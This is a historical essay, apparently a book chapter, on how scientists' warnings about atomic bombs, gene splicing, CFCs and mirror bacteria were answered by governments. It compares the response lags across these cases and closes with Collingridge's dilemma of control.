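In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris and proposed that physicists in Britain, France and the United States publish nothing on the subject. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn confirmed in one afternoon that uranium released neutrons. Fermi had found the same and reluctantly agreed to hold back his paper. Then Joliot's group published its results. Szilard still wanted to wait, arguing that Joliot would agree once he saw that the Americans knew his results but he did not know theirs. The head of the Columbia department decided to publish, partly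 because Rabi wrongly believed that the secret was already out in Illinois. Szilard's plan ended because it needed the consent of every laboratory and one declined.

Szilard then tried to get the American government to take the danger seriously. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939. At a meeting in October, an Army colonel said that it usually took two wars to learn whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. The physicist Eugene Wigner replied that, if so, the Army's budget might need another look. The colonel promised $2,000. No American experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium took place between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940.

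British officials received a stronger case in March 1940. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, had realised that a bomb needed only uranium-235, the light form that makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that about a pound of it would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of dynamite. They admitted that the weight was uncertain, and it was far too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained about 140 pounds of uranium. But they were right that a bomb was feasible and that radioactive dust would kill people miles downwind.

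Frisch and Peierls also foresaw the moral problem. They wrote that Britain could probably not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it an unsuitable weapon. Yet they asked the government to begin production as fast as possible, because Germany might be working on the same idea, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a British one. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so it would be too late to start once Germany was known to have the weapon.

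The memorandum went to the government's committee on air warfare. The Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits it with helping to set up the British bomb project and then the American one, the Manhattan Project. Officials acted on the fear of a German bomb but did little about the danger to civilians. Any country with a rival could use fear of that rival to justify building a bomb, whether or not the rival was building one. Germany never came close to a bomb, so the most urgent part of the warning was a false alarm, though nobody in 1940 could safely have assumed so.

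The secrecy Szilard had asked for now hindered his own work. In June 1940 an American advisory group disbanded at the end of its meeting because some of its members, including Szilard and Fermi, were not citizens. Officials later forbade the chemist Harold Urey to discuss with the two men how to prepare large amounts of uranium-235. Szilard thought this was why American physicists failed to see that a bomb was feasible until the British told them.

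### Warnings from inside the project

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and visited the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. He concluded that the Soviet Union would build its own bomb within a few years of the war's end. In 1944 he asked Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell Joseph Stalin that the weapon was coming, without saying how to make it, and to propose joint control before anyone used it. He thought Stalin would trust such an offer only if it came early.

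Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May went badly. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, to reject Bohr's plan to tell Stalin about the bomb, because they wanted to preserve their lead. They also agreed to have Bohr watched in case he leaked secrets to the Russians. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was already passing secrets to Moscow, so Stalin knew about the bomb anyway, and the Allies' silence gave him one more reason to distrust them. Bohr's plan might still have failed, since Stalin could have built the bomb even if the Allies had told him about theirs.

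By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence officers had found evidence that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, then left Los Alamos because he no longer had a reason to be there, but almost everyone else stayed. At the University of Chicago, whose laboratory had produced the first chain reaction, Szilard began to ask what the scientists there were working for. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) suggests that the doubts arose in Chicago because the scientists there had largely finished their part and had more time to reflect than colleagues who were still building the weapon.

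In the spring of 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum to Roosevelt about a possible arms race with the Soviet Union. Einstein again wrote a letter of introduction, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him what the problem was. Roosevelt died before Szilard could deliver the memorandum. Szilard knew nobody who could reach Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, so he looked for someone on the project from Kansas City, Truman's part of the country. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state.

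Byrnes told Szilard that General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, believed there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard answered that so large a country almost certainly had low-grade ore, which would do. Byrnes also argued that Congress would want to see something for the two billion dollars already spent, and that a show of the bomb might make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in eastern Europe. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by this last argument. He later conceded part of Byrnes's case, saying that governments make policy only under pressure and that there would have been none if the bomb had stayed secret.

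The Chicago laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, then set up a committee under James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, argued that the United States could not keep its lead through secrecy, control of uranium or a larger stockpile. Scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, so secrecy would last a few years at most, and no country could control the world's uranium supply. Having more bombs than an enemy would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened enemy to strike first. It predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon, and that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

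Franck and his colleagues wanted the United States to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It could then offer to give the weapon up if others agreed to supervision. They did not rule out using it on Japan later, after an ultimatum and with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. They argued that if international control looked hopeless, the government should postpone even a demonstration, because every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. Besides international control, the only protection they could think of was to scatter the population and industry of the big American cities.

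Franck took the report to Washington for Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Szilard never learned whether Stimson saw it. An Interim Committee advised Stimson on the bomb. Its scientific panel of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel had practical reasons to oppose a demonstration. It might fail or leave Japan's leaders unmoved, and the Army would have only two bombs ready by early August. Franck and his colleagues had also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though historians disagree about how much the bombs and the Soviet declaration of war each contributed.

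Even so, the panel had judged the proposal mainly as a way of ending the war with Japan, while Franck's committee was more concerned about what would happen afterwards. The committee had also underestimated how quickly the danger would grow. It expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT within ten years, but Los Alamos tested one about that powerful in the New Mexico desert five weeks later.

Szilard decided that arguments about advantage had failed, and in early July he drafted a petition on moral grounds. In *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945), he reminded his colleagues that people condemned the Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. His first version opposed any use of the bomb at that stage of the war. The leading physicists at Chicago signed, but hardly any chemists did. The chemists told him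 that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

A milder version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), drew 70 signatures by 17 July. Szilard and his co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They warned that the first nation to use the new weapon might open "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists should not apply political pressure.

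Franck and others would sign only if the petition went through official channels, and Szilard gave in, which he later regretted. Compton passed it to an Army colonel, who delivered it to Groves on 25 July, the day the Army issued the order to drop the first bomb. Groves kept it until 1 August, then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Truman was in Europe and never saw it. An official wrote the following year that there had been no point in forwarding it, since "the proper authorities" had already settled the question.

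After the war the Army reclassified the petition, partly because readers might learn that the scientists had disagreed. Lists in the National Archives divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them lost or left their jobs. The editor who transcribed the petition infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. Retaliation is plausible but not proved.

### Plans for international control

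The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 ended much of the secrecy that had kept the public from debating questions about the atomic bomb. Within a week, the government published an official history of the project. Its last chapter, *General Summary*, said that in a free country the people should debate such questions.

Szilard's next campaign was much more successful. The War Department had drafted a bill on atomic energy that would have given the armed forces a large role, and it asked the scientists to keep quiet while the bill went through Congress. Szilard had thought the silence was meant to protect delicate international negotiations. When he learned the real reason, he went to the newspapers. A House committee that had closed its hearings after one day had to reopen them, and in 1946 Congress passed a different law that put atomic energy under civilian control. Szilard was still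 no better at persuading officials, but he could now speak to people outside the government.

The international plans also began well. In March 1946 a group under Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, published a proposal that drew heavily on Oppenheimer's ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that letting countries run their own plants and relying on inspectors to catch cheats, as earlier schemes had proposed, would fail because the same uranium and plants could serve power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own the mines and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safe work to individual nations. If a country seized a plant on its territory, the others would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it could build bombs.

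Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only after the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, banning the bomb and destroying the existing stock within three months before discussing controls. The two governments disagreed about who should take the risk in the meantime. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while only the Americans had bombs, and it would have given up its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed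 their bombs with no means of checking whether anyone else was building them. On 1 July, two weeks into the talks, the United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. A less demanding plan might have failed too, because in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. Joseph Weiner, a former wartime official, had predicted roughly this outcome at a meeting in Chicago soon after Hiroshima. He said there would be no agreement on inspection and that America alone would have the bomb for some years, until Russia got one too.

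### Informed, but not free to stop

Late knowledge of the risks does not explain this outcome. Frisch and Peierls described the weapon and its effect on civilians more than five years before Hiroshima, and Bohr foresaw the arms race a year before the first test. The harm from an atomic explosion is also almost immediate, so nobody had to wait decades to count the victims, as Doll did with asbestos workers.

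The project began out of fear of Germany, but it continued after that fear had gone. By 1945 the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union had given officials new reasons to finish the bomb, and they also had an enormous investment to justify. In about three years, and without any commercial sales, the bomb had become as hard to give up as products that had been on the market for decades.

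Secrecy kept nearly everyone who might have objected out of the decision. Congress did not debate the bomb, newspapers could not report on it, and many of the people building it did not know what it was. The scientists who did know could speak only to their superiors, most of whom were committed to finishing the weapon. Truman received his first full briefing only after he became president. He had the authority to stop the project, but he had been in office for less than four months when the first bomb was dropped, and his advisers treated its use as settled. There was a good argument for secrecy while Germany might have been racing to build the same weapon, but by the summer of 1945 secrecy was also protecting the decision from criticism.

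Stopping the American project would not have removed the danger for good. As Franck's committee observed, Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts by 1940. At most, a pause might have given Bohr's kind of diplomacy a chance.

Defenders of the scientists reply that their warnings shaped later nuclear controls. Franck's committee had suggested rationing uranium ore or keeping exact accounts of every pound mined, with international agents on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check countries' accounts of their nuclear material. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits most of the world's states not to acquire nuclear weapons. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* discusses the Franck Report alongside the treaty and calls the treaty imperfect but respected, except by North Korea.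 That is too generous, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons.

The treaties do resemble the warnings, but it is harder to show that the warnings caused them. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened governments far more than any report had, and by then the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. The scientists had worked out methods of control well before governments were willing to use them. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment 60 years after the Franck Report, judged that the report's questions about fissile material and the arms race were still unresolved.

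The first broad binding limit on nuclear weapons, a 1963 treaty that banned all but underground tests, came 19 years after Bohr's appeals in 1944. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 26 years after them. Both response lags are shorter than the 33 years for asbestos in Britain. There is still no effective control of nuclear weapons, and nine states now have them.

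## 1974 to 1987: gene splicing and the ozone layer

In the summer of 1974 scientists published two warnings within a month of each other, one about the gas in spray cans and the other about a new way of combining genes. The US government had binding rules on gene splicing by 1976 and on spray cans by 1978. By comparison, Britain had taken 33 years to regulate asbestos, and the United States took 51 to regulate leaded petrol. The speed is especially surprising because in 1974 neither technology was known to have harmed anyone.

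### The gene-splicing letters

Gene splicing joins DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Researchers usually put this into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, phoned Berg to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and carried the virus's genes into people. Berg was irritated, but he couldn't convince himself that the risk was zero, so he put the experiment off.

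By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier method of splicing genes that many laboratories could copy. When Boyer described it at a conference in June, members of the audience asked for a public letter. The conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. *Science* printed their letter in September.

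Their letter only just qualifies as a credible warning. An official could have confirmed that the method worked and that SV40 gave hamsters tumours, but there were no sick workers to examine or factories to inspect.

The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. The eleven signers admitted that the risk was only a possible one and that they had little data. They included James Watson, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, as well as Cohen and Boyer, so some of the people best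 able to do the experiments were offering to stop.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied with Berg's request. Leo Szilard had asked physicists for similar restraint in 1939, but his plan collapsed when one group in Paris refused. Berg asked for less. Biologists had to postpone some experiments for a few months and could publish everything else. They also had no fear comparable to the physicists' fear that Hitler might get an atomic bomb first.

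### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide how the work could restart. Some wanted no rules at all. Watson, who had signed the letter the previous July, now thought the pause should simply end. On the third evening, lawyers explained that a worker who fell ill could sue the laboratory, which seems to have made people take the discussion more seriously. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone supported it the next day.

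*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched experiments to four levels of containment according to their estimated risk. The minimal level required little more than a lab coat and a ban on eating at the bench. At the high level, researchers had to work behind airlocks, shower on the way out and treat the air before releasing it. DNA from mammals required stricter containment than DNA from frogs or insects because mammals were more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. The statement called for postponing a few experiments, such as those using genes from the most dangerous germs.

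The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for a second barrier inside the bacterium, by using strains too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Suppose that one bacterium in a thousand escapes the room and one in a million survives outside it. If the two barriers fail independently, only one in a billion gets through both. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama built such a strain, which needed nutrients that the human gut does not supply. People at Asilomar had expected this to take weeks, but it took him about a year.

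In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the scheme into detailed guidelines. Its grant holders had to follow them or risk losing their funding, but private companies did not have to comply. Counting from Singer and Söll's letter, the response lag was three years. Congress debated several bills and passed none, but Britain required laboratories to notify the authorities of gene-splicing work from 1978. The lag would therefore be five years if only laws, and not grant conditions, counted as a response.

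The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. By then specialists had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into a germ that could cause an epidemic. In one test, researchers fed mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. Containment levels made the guidelines easy to relax, because the agency could move an experiment down a level without repealing anything.

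### Was Asilomar a success?

Fifty years later, the epidemics that people feared from spliced bacteria have not appeared. It is hard to credit the precautions for this, since thousands of laboratories later did the once-restricted experiments under much weaker rules. The warning would look like a false alarm if it had predicted an epidemic, but Berg and his colleagues had said, correctly, that nobody knew the risk.

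The safety rules did make some research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a British government site with a maximum-security laboratory. After weeks of work there, they found they had copied rat insulin by mistake. Even so, American regulators approved human insulin made by gene-spliced bacteria in 1982, so the rules can't have held medicine back for long.

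Other critics object to who was at the conference and what they discussed. GMWatch (2025), a campaign site opposed to genetically modified crops, quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that the participants had focused "on the means, not the ends". They left out the genetic alteration of people and the deliberate abuse of the research. Inf'OGM (2025), a French campaign site, reports that the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications.

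The neglect of weapons was the worst of these omissions. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret programme that later used genetic methods to make germs more dangerous. Biosafety levels would not have stopped it. The best defence of this omission is that an international convention already banned biological weapons, and 140 biologists could hardly have enforced it.

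Berg defended the agenda by saying that they had only a few days. In *Innovation and biotechnology*, an editorial for the fiftieth anniversary, Smyth and Pavlovich argue that inviting the people who had done the experiments produced guidelines based on the best available science. Both points are fair as far as safety goes. Biologists knew most about whether a bacterium could survive in the gut, but they had no special authority to decide how much risk their neighbours should accept.

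In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to judge it. After months of hearings, the panel let the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the city made those safeguards law in 1977. Some scientists had feared that a lay panel would panic, but its members reached much the same conclusion as the National Institutes of Health.

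In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for an anniversary conference, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* records that the organisers put biological weapons on the agenda this time, along with artificial intelligence (AI) and the release of modified organisms. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) reports an open statement that challenged the democratic legitimacy of any proposals from the meeting.

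An interviewee in Central Florida Public Media's *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) said it was possible in 1975 to keep things "under control". He had since come to think that researchers should not be the only people with a say, and he doubted that anyone could repeat the original meeting, because the tools are now cheap, easy to use and widespread.

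### Chlorofluorocarbons

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in petrol, also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The refrigerators of the 1920s used gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 Midgley breathed in some of the new gas in front of an audience and blew out a candle with it, to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans, foam and air conditioners.

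CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe in a kitchen but also meant that nothing near the ground destroyed them. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, found traces of CFCs in the air all over the Atlantic. The total was close to all the CFCs that factories had ever made, and he wrote that this posed no conceivable hazard.

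Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where the gas would end up. In June 1974 they published their answer in *Nature*. CFC molecules drift upward for years until they reach the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms, while ordinary oxygen has two. At that height the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off the CFC, and the chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone:

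Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

When the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, it gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is now free to react with more ozone. One atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a less reactive compound. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

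Chemists could test each step in a laboratory, so officials had results they could check. But nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. CFCs stay in the air for many decades, so if governments waited until they could measure a loss, it would last for most of a century.

### From spray cans to a treaty

DuPont, the largest producer, answered that the theory was unproven. It promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. A trade magazine published speculation that Rowland was working for the KGB. Meanwhile, many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1975 the household products company S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in its own. The National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory in 1976, and the government banned CFCs in nearly all sprays in 1978, four years after the paper.

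CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, which accounted for about half of American use. Makers could switch to butane, which was cheaper, or sell a pump or a roll-on stick. Refrigerators had no ready alternative. Interest then faded, partly because the forecasts kept changing. In 1979 the academy expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. DuPont stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. Other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s they had offset the reduction from spray cans.

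In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third since the 1970s. An American satellite had recorded the same decline, but the software had flagged such low readings as probable errors. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the cause of ozone loss but had not foreseen the Antarctic hole. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of winds traps very cold air over Antarctica in winter. Clouds form in this air and, when sunlight returns, speed up the reactions that destroy ozone.

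Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It committed richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave poorer ones ten more years and restricted trade with countries that did not join. Research aircraft were still flying through the ozone hole, and scientists on the project did not announce that chlorine was clearly involved until two weeks later. Diplomats therefore signed before anyone had settled the cause of the hole, relying on a theory they had been arguing about for 13 years.

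The industry had changed its position in 1986, when DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. A lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the American government towards new domestic rules, and DuPont did not want to face them while its European competitors sold freely. It also thought it could make substitutes if the price of CFCs rose enough. The example is perhaps most useful for showing that a company can have commercial reasons to support limits on its own product.

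Halving CFC use would not have been enough. But the negotiators had arranged for regular scientific reviews, and governments tightened the limits in 1990 and 1992. Richer countries stopped nearly all production in 1996, and other countries did so in 2010.

| | Gene splicing | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1972, first spliced DNA | About 1930, first sales |
| First credible warning | 1973, Singer and Söll | 1974, Molina and Rowland |
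| First binding control | 1976, NIH guidelines | 1978, US aerosol ban |
| Response lag | 3 years | 4 years |
| International treaty in force | None specific to the early experiments | 1989, 15 years after the warning |
| Effective control | No clear date, since no harm appeared | 1996 in richer countries, 2010 elsewhere |
| First credible warning to effective control | No figure | 22 and 36 years |

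CFCs had been on sale for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland did their calculation, far longer than it then took to introduce a first control. For much of that time, nobody could have detected CFCs in the air.

### Has the ozone layer recovered?

The ozone layer is still recovering. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic recovery would come 92 years after the 1974 warning.

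Some newer estimates put recovery a little later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that researchers expect the hole to recover by the 2070s. Factories still use some ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, which the protocol allows. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay recovery by up to a decade. Only the executive summary of NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has appeared so far, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

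The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole mainly to unusually strong polar winds. The amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a better guide, and it has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole formed.

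Because the disaster never came, people sometimes ask whether the danger from CFCs was exaggerated. Atmospheric scientists have had to answer by simulating a world that kept using them. A 2009 study led by Paul Newman of NASA estimated that unchecked growth in CFC production would have destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The exact figure depends on how fast production would have grown, but the underlying chemistry is very well established. The ozone warning is a good example of a self-defeating prophecy, since it helped prevent the disaster it predicted, but the warning about gene splicing probably isn't one.

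### Mirror bacteria

The closest recent parallel to the 1974 letter on gene splicing concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, and a 299-page technical report, about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and other microbes that kill ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria got out, they could infect people, animals and plants and spread with little to stop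 them.

The group judged that a mirror bacterium was "at least a decade away" and would need large investment and major technical advances, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of the scientists had wanted to make one. Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began work on a mirror cell around 2018. They now think nobody should continue unless compelling evidence shows that the risk is acceptable.

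They are not asking for an end to all mirror chemistry. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The proposals, as summarized on slides from the National Academies, would let that work continue, along with research on ordinary synthetic cells, and suggest considering rules for the technologies that lead towards a mirror organism. The hard cases are technologies that fit both descriptions, such as a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins. It could make drugs more cheaply, but it would also be one of the most difficult parts of a mirror cell to build.

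Some scientists doubt that the danger is as great as the group fears. British government advisers have pointed out that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but make it worse at infecting cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. It would also find less to eat, since most of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. The group replies that some nutrients have no handedness and that certain bacteria can live on those.

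Biologists eventually relaxed about gene splicing after they built altered organisms and watched them. They could test a weakened *E. coli* in a sealed room because they expected any mistake to stay small. Nobody can settle the question of mirror organisms by building one and watching it, but researchers can still learn a good deal from mirror molecules, for instance by measuring how immune cells respond to them.

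By late 2026 the warning about mirror life had led to many meetings. AAI, a society of American immunologists, had reported plans for discussions in Paris, Manchester and Singapore (AAI, 2025), and the Singapore conference was held on 28 September 2026. The US National Academies held a workshop and published the proceedings as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March, according to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

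John Glass, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’*, says that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a large private funder of science, will not support efforts to create mirror organisms. Glass also wants laws. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urge American policymakers to start on legislation and treaties now, because these take years. They have little confidence in attempts to cope with a mirror organism after someone has made it. So far, though, these measures are only reports, talks and one funder's decision, and none would stop a laboratory with its own money.

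### Why the responses were fast

In 1974 relatively few laboratories could splice genes, and a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter. Regulators could deal with these laboratories and companies far more easily than with the countless building sites where workers cut asbestos. But having few producers does not guarantee early regulation, since even fewer companies made the lead additive, and they held off national controls for half a century.

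In 1925, Surgeon General Hugh Cumming had no power over the makers of leaded gasoline. The NIH, by contrast, could withhold grants, and from 1976 the Toxic Substances Control Act let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict dangerous chemicals. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized countries that didn't join. It also helped that governments and universities paid for much of the research on ozone, whereas the lead industry had paid for nearly all the research on its own product.

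Substitutes explain much of the timing. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans, where butane could replace them, but waited years to restrict them in refrigerators. Weakened bacteria also let biologists continue with most of their experiments. Alcohol was an alternative to lead in petrol, but it would have earned General Motors much less. DuPont, by contrast, could hope to sell the replacements for CFCs itself.

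Acting is also easier before anyone has much to lose. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first gene-splicing companies, the following year, and a pause would have been harder to arrange once he had investors. Late action can still work, as it did with CFCs. Giving them up after half a century of use took a treaty, new products and a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Governments are still paying into the fund, and in November 2026 they agreed on a budget of $695 million for the next three years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

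There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most, especially as they tended to occur together. Mirror bacteria meet several of them. Few laboratories have the skills to make them, mirror molecules alone offer most of the medical benefits, and little money is at stake. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for the work, both from 2019 and worth nearly $4 million in total. But leverage is weak, because no single agency pays for this research worldwide as the NIH paid for American biology in 1976. A government that wanted a mirror organism could fund the work in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons.

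## 1980: Collingridge's dilemma of control

When biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, the technique had no commercial uses and hardly anyone stood to lose money. In *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge (1980), a British scholar of technology policy, argued that societies seldom act this early because they usually know too little, and that by the time they know enough, they have come to depend on the technology. He called this the dilemma of control. He advised spending less effort on predicting what a technology will do and more on keeping the ability to change it.

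### Two conditions that seldom hold together

Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it. While a technology is young, engineers can change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects on society to justify making them do so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as his book puts it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The dilemma combines a knowledge problem early on with a power problem later.

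Collingridge's main illustration was the car, according to the philosopher Marvin Croy in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908, Croy writes, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the drain on oil or the changes in social life. Croy also lists lead in petrol among the unforeseeable problems. Even a perfect understanding of the cars of 1908 would not have revealed this problem, because nobody discovered the additive until 1921.

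Even inventors may not foresee how people will use their machines. Sollie's *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who designed the telephone for business and reportedly could not imagine people using it for private conversation.

Collingridge took most of his evidence from the 1960s and 1970s. According to Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks*, he studied nuclear power and the main sources of air and water pollution, and used earlier evidence for the car. Across his 1980 book and another in 1992, he also covered prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes in poor countries and the American space shuttle. Nearly all of these are big, expensive and slow to build, so they were likely to support a theory about technologies that are hard to change.

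### How entrenchment works

A technology becomes entrenched partly because other technologies come to depend on it. Suppose a family with a new car buys a house fifteen miles from work. Many of their neighbours do the same, so the bus company loses passengers and drops the route. A supermarket opens on the main road with a large car park, and the village shop closes. Each decision was sensible, and nobody was trying to stop the government from controlling cars. But the family now can't get to work or buy food without a car, and a government that wants fewer cars also has to provide buses and shops.

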